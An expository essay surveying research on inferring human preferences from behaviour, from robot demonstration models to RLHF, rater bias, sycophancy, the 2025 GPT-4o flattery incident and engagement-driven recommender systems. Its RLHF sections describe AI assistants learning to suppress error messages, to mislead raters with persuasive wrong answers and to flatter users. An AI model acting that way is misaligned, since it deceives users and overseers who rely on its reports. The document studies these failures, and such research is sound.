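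Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may cross the grass, and knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just getting somewhere (a literal human) uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees someone use the pavement. The probability that the grass is allowed falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, if the robot assumes a literal human, and to zero if it assumes a teacher.

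A literal robot that meets a teacher draws too weak a conclusion, which more demonstrations can strengthen. A robot that expects a teacher and meets a literal human becomes certain of something that may be false. Milli and Dragan prove that this difference is general. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and the teaching human, let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that expect them, and let U be the shared payoff:

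U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects. The middle one holds because, by definition, the teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does. So the literal robot is never the worse choice when the robot's assumption is wrong.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids with safe tiles and tiles that carried a penalty. Some were only earning points, while others knew that a learner would study their path. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did worst with people who weren't. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. It had done better than the literal robot in simulations, where the teachers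 followed the model exactly.

Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When this mixture was simulated, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. The real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

### Why predictive accuracy is a poor check

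Predictive accuracy, the obvious test of a behavioural model, can favour a model that gets the person's preferences wrong. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal. A model in which the person simply enjoys dull work makes only one wrong prediction, so it predicts better than a model that has the goal right but misjudges two of the days.

Scoring by probabilities helps because it penalises a confident mistake on the last day. If the first model gives dull work a 99% chance every day, its total log score is 99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or about −5.6. But the second model still scores lower if it gives each day's action a probability below about 94.5%, which could easily happen if it has the right goal but predicts the schedule only loosely. The first model's error becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the model predicts that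 the person will ignore it and carry on with the dull work.

The details of how someone works might reveal their goal. Steinhardt and Evans take this possibility seriously but mention a discouraging precedent. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet tree-based language models had been worse than simpler models at predicting the next word.

Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring the preferences behind it. Their example has nine observations, which can be pictured as orders from nine café customers. Of the three customers who prefer tea, two order it and one orders the house special. Of the six who prefer coffee, four order it and two order the special. One model correctly predicts that a third of each group orders the special. The other wrongly predicts that two thirds of those who prefer coffee order it.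 The nine orders are four times as probable under the first model as under the second.

A learner sees only the orders and starts with even odds on each customer's preference. Under either model, a plain order of tea or coffee reveals the preference with certainty. When a customer orders the special, the odds stay even under the accurate model, but the inaccurate model gives a two-thirds chance that the customer prefers coffee. Two of the three customers who ordered the special do prefer coffee, so the inaccurate model gives a better estimate of their preferences.

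The wrong model wins because its error cancels an error in the learner's prior, which treats coffee lovers and tea lovers as equally common when coffee lovers are twice as common. With the right prior, the accurate model would do just as well. The example is therefore less alarming than the theorem sounds, but it shows that improving one part of a learner can make its inferences worse if another part stays wrong. The 99-day case does not depend on two errors cancelling.

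### Slower learning and reversed preferences

Whether a wrong model merely slows a learner down or turns it against the truth depends on a quantity that one can calculate in a simulation. Suppose the learner compares the true reward function with its opposite. After each choice, it multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by

P(choice | true reward) / P(choice | opposite reward)

using its own behavioural model. Over a long record, what matters is the average logarithm of this ratio for the choices the person really makes. If the average is positive, the learner approaches the truth. If it is negative, every further batch of data makes the learner more confident in the opposite.

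If the two candidate gaps for Bob, the reluctant smoker, are +1 and −1 and β is 1, each day without cigarettes adds 1 to the log-likelihood ratio and each day with them subtracts 1. He abstains on 20% of days, so the average daily change is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Setting β to 3 makes it −1.8, and he gets the unwanted cigarettes sooner. If he abstained on 60% of days, the average would be +0.2, and the learner would get the direction right even though its model predicts that he abstains on 73% of days.

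In a simple choice like this, a wrong noise level therefore changes only how fast the learner infers the preference. A literal robot's cautious reading of a teacher has the same effect. The sign of the inferred preference can flip when a bias or a missing option makes people choose what the model counts as worse, as in the examples of Alice's first eight days, the short-sighted walker and the route through the lava. Alice's learner recovers at the end only because her last action is so hard to explain.

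Some errors do neither, but leave the estimate slightly wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, or who act more or less randomly than the learner assumes. A reward function close to the true one would explain their behaviour, so the learner converges on that function, and no number of demonstrations corrects the error.

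These simulations make the learner's task easier than it would be in practice. Freedman and colleagues' robot always had the true reward function among its candidates, and Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person a single bias. Much current work doesn't simulate systematic bias at all. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, but they model the demonstrations with the Boltzmann rule and the comparisons with Bradley-Terry, both of which allow only for random mistakes.

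Small worlds also come with a defined list of situations and actions, which real records lack. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who keeps forgetting their laptop password. A learner might infer that this person wants to reset it. They also imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. To infer what the pilot values, a learner must first determine whether the blow was an action at all. A designer who uses an off-the-shelf program to label actions in the video will settle that question without noticing.

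## Controlled studies of human feedback in language-model training

Developers of language models mostly avoid having to decide what counts as an action. They show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better, so they have a record of both the options and the choice. They still need a rule that links the choice to a preference, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rule is usually the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers can vary the raters, the data and the training separately, so they can often trace an error in the trained model to its source.

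### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that can already answer questions, known as the base model. It produces two answers to a prompt x, and a rater picks one. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developers fit a reward model r̂, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives a score. They choose its parameters to minimise the average of

−ln σ( r̂(x, chosen answer) − r̂(x, rejected answer) )

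The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability using the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. This fit assumes that each choice is a noisy report of one reward function shared by all raters, so any disagreement between them is random error.

The developers then train the language model to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

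average of r̂ − (1/η) × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

The KL term penalises the trained model for moving away from the base model, and η sets how hard the training pushes for reward.

This procedure can infer the wrong preferences even from raters who never make a mistake, if their choices don't mean what the formula assumes. Raters can also be wrong about which answer is better, and a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

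### Raters who want different things

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, the other 40% prefer B by 10 units, and every rater picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fit treats the 40% of choices for B as mistakes by raters who prefer A. But the raters' average preference for A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, which puts B far ahead.

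Surprisingly, less reliable raters would make the result more accurate. If all raters followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, those with a mild preference for A would pick B 27% of the time. A's share would drop to 44%, and the fit would put B ahead by 0.25, which is the right direction but far below 3.4.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. The chatbot learns to leave it out, so most users have slightly less to read, but the poorer students miss information they badly need.

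With more than two answers, the learned rewards follow a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they rank answers by **Borda count**, which here means an answer's average chance of beating another answer from the set. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. At the best fit (leaving out a small correction that keeps the scores finite), the wins that the model predicts for answer a must equal the wins it really had:

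Σ σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = Σ P(a beats b), with both sums running over the other answers b

A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answers with more wins must get the higher scores.

Borda counts have well-known oddities. If an answer C is added to the example and every rater ranks it just below B, the majority's order becomes A, B, C and the minority's becomes B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for a total of 1.4, so B now gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If the majority falsely claimed to like B least, B's total would drop to 0.8 and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understood the training would have an incentive to lie in this way.

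The hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer. Otherwise, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. In the two-answer example, the 40% would make the same choices if they preferred B by 0.1 instead of 10. The strength of their preference isn't in the data, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a better one wouldn't be enough. Average utility may not be the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

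Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters were asked to pick the more helpful answer in about half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. A reward model trained on the whole dataset receives no information about which instruction the raters had. The researchers gave several reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

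They could also detect the mixture by training reward models that give each answer a spread of possible scores, then measuring how much of the total variation in scores depended on the visible text. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer who saw the combined figure would know that the reward model's inputs were missing something, but not what.

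Siththaranjan and colleagues also count irrationality as hidden context. This makes sense mathematically but hides a practical difference. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, developers can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the 40% have different needs or were misled by an answer, because the fit is the same either way. Developers should give the 40% more weight in the first case and less in the second. Horter and colleagues do the latter by lowering β for choices that a language model flags as biased.

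### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who choose sensibly but can't see everything that matters. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and a rater judges its work by the resulting log, but the assistant can suppress error messages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with an error message −5, a failure with the message suppressed −6, and not trying 0. Installing normally is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and installing with messages suppressed is worth 0. But a suppressed failure leaves the same empty log as not trying. A rater who thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure will value it at −0.6. To this rater, suppressing messages seems to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7,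 so RLHF trains the assistant to do it. Installing normally would get the higher rating only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's results and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

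RLHF finds the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is worth less than the truly best one, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, so either the rater overestimates it more (higher E⁺) or underestimates it less (lower E⁻). Lang and colleagues call the first case **deceptive inflation** and the second **overjustification**, because in the second the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, some installations print nothing when they succeed. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want to read. The result assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

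The raters in these examples judge as well as they can from what they see, and the error comes from a formula that assumes they see everything. Lang and colleagues therefore tried giving the learner a correct account of what a simulated rater saw and believed. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of their four tests, while the corrected version found it in three (in one of those, they think, by luck). It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed messages, so ratings cannot show how much the user values one outcome relative to the other. As with Bob's cravings, correcting the model of the person turned a misspecified problem into an unidentifiable one. Lang and colleagues also found a case where some of the reward functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

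Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings do determine the reward, a slightly wrong account of the rater's beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong reward. But a developer would need such an account for every rater, covering everything that rater didn't see. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people in complex environments don't form beliefs about the whole situation.

### Confident and agreeable answers

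Raters also misjudge what they can see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's answers were. Assertiveness distorted people's judgements of how many errors an answer contained, and people preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes. The study found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model more assertive, which would follow if the reward model had learned to score confident answers higher.

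Researchers have paid more attention to **sycophancy**, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. The classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to label 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which fitted the user's stated beliefs better. Predictions based on these labels matched the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted a choice. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, though, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

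That study's measurements of chatbots are now outdated (one model it tested, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged). It also did not establish whether the agreement that raters rewarded was justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates justified from unjustified agreement by using a language model to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 answers, the model's grades matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

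Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
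| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, for example +14.5% for valid factual claims in HH-RLHF. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who like it. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims about morals and relationships is large, and a reward model trained on those choices would probably learn to favour telling people that they had behaved well.

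Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might choose agreement over truth. The rater may know the user is wrong and still prefer the more supportive answer, or may share the user's mistake. Only in the second case does the rater misjudge the facts. If raters often share the user's mistake, the bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures fit this conjecture but don't test it, since the datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

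*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people's reactions to sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI advice about a conflict. Sycophancy raised the rated quality of the response by 0.38 points, trust in the AI's performance by 0.29 and willingness to use it again by 0.51. It also increased people's confidence that they were in the right by 1.08 points and reduced their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.53. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes similar findings elsewhere, including that participants rated sycophantic models as less biased.

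These ratings may accurately reflect how much people liked the advice, but they are a poor guide to whether it helped them. A company that trains a model on these ratings will tend to reward flattery, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### Training that raised approval of wrong answers

If raters have weaknesses, training could teach a model to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this had happened under ordinary conditions. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers produced before and after training. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote short programs, and 10 students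 had ten minutes to test each one.

People approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. To measure how misleading the wrong answers were, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With a second reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena choices, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

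Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning of it, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. As a result, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't assess whether its answers were correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

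Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task with the full passages, the Chatbot Arena reward model and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two set-ups.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters often can't check a long document. This point has some merit, but their paper hadn't mentioned the restriction, and their own human judges did have the passage. Their measurements of human approval are still valid. They show that training against a judge who can't check the facts produces persuasive wrong answers, much as Lang and colleagues' theory predicts, but they are weak evidence that RLHF does so when the reward model has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising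 for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

### Why optimising harder enlarges the error

A small bias in the raters can become a large bias in the trained model. Shapira and colleagues start from the exact solution to the training problem, in which the probability of an answer y is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(η r̂(x, y))

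Suppose raters in 60% of comparisons choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. The learned reward then favours agreement by ln 1.5. For simplicity, assume all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power η. A base model that agrees with the false belief 20% of the time will do so 27% of the time at η = 1, 65% at η = 5 and 94% at η = 10. Even if raters chose agreement only 56% of the time, about the largest preference Sharma and colleagues found for any one feature, the model would agree 74% of the time at η = 10.

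The reward model's error is the same size throughout. More optimisation just makes the trained model act on it more consistently. Where scores vary within each group, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(η r̂)) / E[exp(η r̂)]

Here A is 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise, and both the covariance and the average are over the base model's answers. Agreement increases if agreeing answers are over-represented among those with the highest scores. If the base model almost never agrees with the false belief, the covariance is close to zero and agreement changes little.

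The same thing happens when a developer, instead of retraining the model, draws N answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the score overrates the highest-scoring of 10 answers by about 1.1, and the highest-scoring of 100 by about 1.8. In this example true quality rises by the same amount, so the search is still worthwhile. The search does harm when the errors favour bad answers, as they do if agreeing with a falsehood raises the score.

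Harder optimisation can also reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, so light training (η = 0.2) increases agreement. At η = 1, training favours the rare corrections that score 5 strongly enough that agreement falls. A developer who tested only a lightly trained model could therefore wrongly expect more training to increase agreement.

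Shapira and colleagues propose a statistic, B, to predict the learned bias from raters' choices before any training. B is the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, B equals the average gap between the learned rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. If the model is misspecified, B can even have the wrong sign, which they prove with an example.

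In the example, answers a and b agree with the user's false belief, and c and d correct it. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time and c over b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The value of B is +0.316, which favours agreement, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.066.

The learned reward in this case is less perverse than it sounds. The agreeing answers win only 48% of their comparisons with the correcting ones, weighted by how often the base model produces each answer. The fit has to match that overall rate, for the same reason that it follows the Borda count. B is positive because a 98% preference counts heavily in log-odds. Swapping the two groups' labels gives a more worrying case, where B suggests that raters favour correction but the reward model learns to favour agreement.

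Shapira and colleagues also prove that the sign of B is reliable when B is large compared with the misfit. If the raters' and the model's probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the model's predictions for these mixed pairs are off by ε on average, the guarantee requires B to exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 5 percentage points, the threshold is 0.56, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 64% of the time. Smaller leans, including most of those that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, might not be enough to determine the direction.

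Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. This helps to explain why some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues had earlier optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2.

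Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement may partly reflect tone, because they produced the two sets of responses with different instructions, one of which asked the model to be supportive. The study also used reward models with at most about 7 billion parameters, while developers often use much larger ones.

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or with AI models that apply them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a version of this. They had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, and used the resulting grades to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. After 1,000 training steps, criteria that emphasised one of these values led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than criteria that played it down. The researchers had picked these values because they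 seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions. The bias in this experiment came from the written criteria, not from human raters' misjudgements.

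## Observations of deployed chatbots and recommender systems

Companies that run chatbots and social media feeds learn from the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people, but they publish little about what they find. In the best-documented failure, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering users.

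### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training in more detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

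An extra signal can tip a model towards flattery even if the signal is often useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs data carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

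Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test prompts, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives more detail from four employees. The A/B test included several candidate versions. Users preferred the responses of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released HH because of the A/B results, which it later called the wrong decision.

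The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people press thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The staff who objected judged the model by their own idea of a good answer.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about a day.

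The older version had a similar problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The April changes therefore can't explain all of GPT-4o's flattery.

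Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This last change replaces one behavioural model with another, since it assumes people's approval is better evidence of what they want after they have lived with the advice for a while.

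### Mistake, motive or preference

OpenAI's explanation is essentially that it had the wrong model of user behaviour. It took a thumbs-up as a sign that a response was good, but people sometimes press the button for other reasons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

But OpenAI may have wanted engagement anyway. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. However, OpenAI also dropped HH within days and, in August, replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5. Dropping HH is weak evidence about motive, though,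 because HH had become a public embarrassment.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This infers users' preferences from their behaviour, which is the disputed step. A company that earns money from visits has little reason to question that inference, even if it is mistaken.

It's also possible that many users preferred what they got. Users in the A/B tests apparently did, and when GPT-5 arrived, some people complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes how strong these bonds can be, even in people without delusions. OpenAI soon announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". According to the announcement, as quoted by a user in the OpenAI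 forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

Other users disliked the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who checked ChatGPT's praise against other chatbots, or pretended to be somebody else to see whether its opinion changed. Some thought ChatGPT's closing remarks were meant to keep them engaged. People who discuss sycophancy online are not a random sample, and those who complained about HH may not have been the ones who missed GPT-4o. A single reward signal has to serve both someone who wants company and someone who wants a business plan checked, though both can be right about what they want.

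OpenAI has, or could collect, the data to narrow this down. It could retrain the April model without the thumbs signal and see how much of the flattery disappeared. To find out whether users really preferred HH, it could wait a few weeks, then show a random sample of the A/B testers the advice they had received next to the older model's answer. If most stood by their original ratings, the preference was probably real, and if many reversed them, the ratings had been misleading. The best evidence of the company's motives would be its records of other launches, especially any in which return rates rose while later satisfaction fell, or the reverse. The HH decision isn't quite such a case, because the evidence against HH was the unease of some staff.

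### Reports on later chatbots

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was trained directly against sycophancy, using a score for how sycophantic each response was as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The results from real users are more persuasive, because a model could learn to satisfy a grader on familiar kinds of prompt without improving much elsewhere.

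This remedy adds OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy as a counterweight to what users reward, but it doesn't infer users' preferences any better. It may well be an improvement, though it rests on a normative assumption that the company chose.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for models released in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy but does cover emotional reliance and self-harm. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for its predecessor. The score for emotional reliance also fell, from 98.9% to 96.1%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Experiments with real users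 showed no increase in bad responses of either kind, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy between the simulated and real-user results.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, according to a passage from the company that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. On these subjects, the chatbot usually gets one side of the story or can't check the facts. The pattern fits the laboratory finding that users of a public chatbot website leaned strongly towards agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. The figures don't show that user ratings caused the behaviour, and the classifier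 may be less reliable on such subjects.

Progress since then is hard to judge. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports sycophancy scores from Anthropic's automated audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over roughly 4,000 investigations, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The difference is small, and an average audit score doesn't measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday conversations.

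Results may also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same prompts to four chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, through their consumer apps and through developer interfaces. Some pairs of prompts described the same conflict from each party's side, to test whether the chatbot would back whoever was asking. If sycophancy differs between the two access modes, tests through developer interfaces can overstate or understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter.

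### A platform that wants its users to be happy

Social media companies have been inferring preferences from engagement for much longer. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform could harm its users this way even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

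Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self gets an average value v from each item it still wants to see, and after each item there is a probability q that it wants to continue. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self acts faster. With probability p, which they call **moreishness**, an item tempts the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item even if the considered self wants to stop.

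The considered self therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Once it has had enough, the user still views another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing and cost W each. This gives

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered self knows all this in advance, so if welfare would be negative, the user never visits and both quantities are zero.

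Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the considered self wants five items. The platform can observe session length but not welfare, and it gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Average items viewed | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer until the user abruptly quits, so a platform that measures session length would count every step before that as an improvement. At p = 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the user stays away.

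Suppose the platform instead makes its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.875 and leaving p at zero. Sessions again go from five items to eight, but welfare rises to 8, whereas it fell to 2 when moreishness produced the same increase. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from average session length.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when users have no impulsive self. If two instructional videos worth 4 each would answer someone's question, welfare is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6. If the platform spreads the answer over five videos worth 2 each, welfare falls to 5 × (2 − 1) = 5, while engagement more than doubles. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, within this model, engagement and welfare can conflict only when the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or holds people's interest for longer but has a lower value per item. Maximising engagement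 is nearly optimal for welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

They also suggest ways to find out which case applies. A platform could ask people how many items they had meant to view. In the example, users who meant to view five items but viewed eight have an excess of three, which implies p = 0.75. The platform could also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

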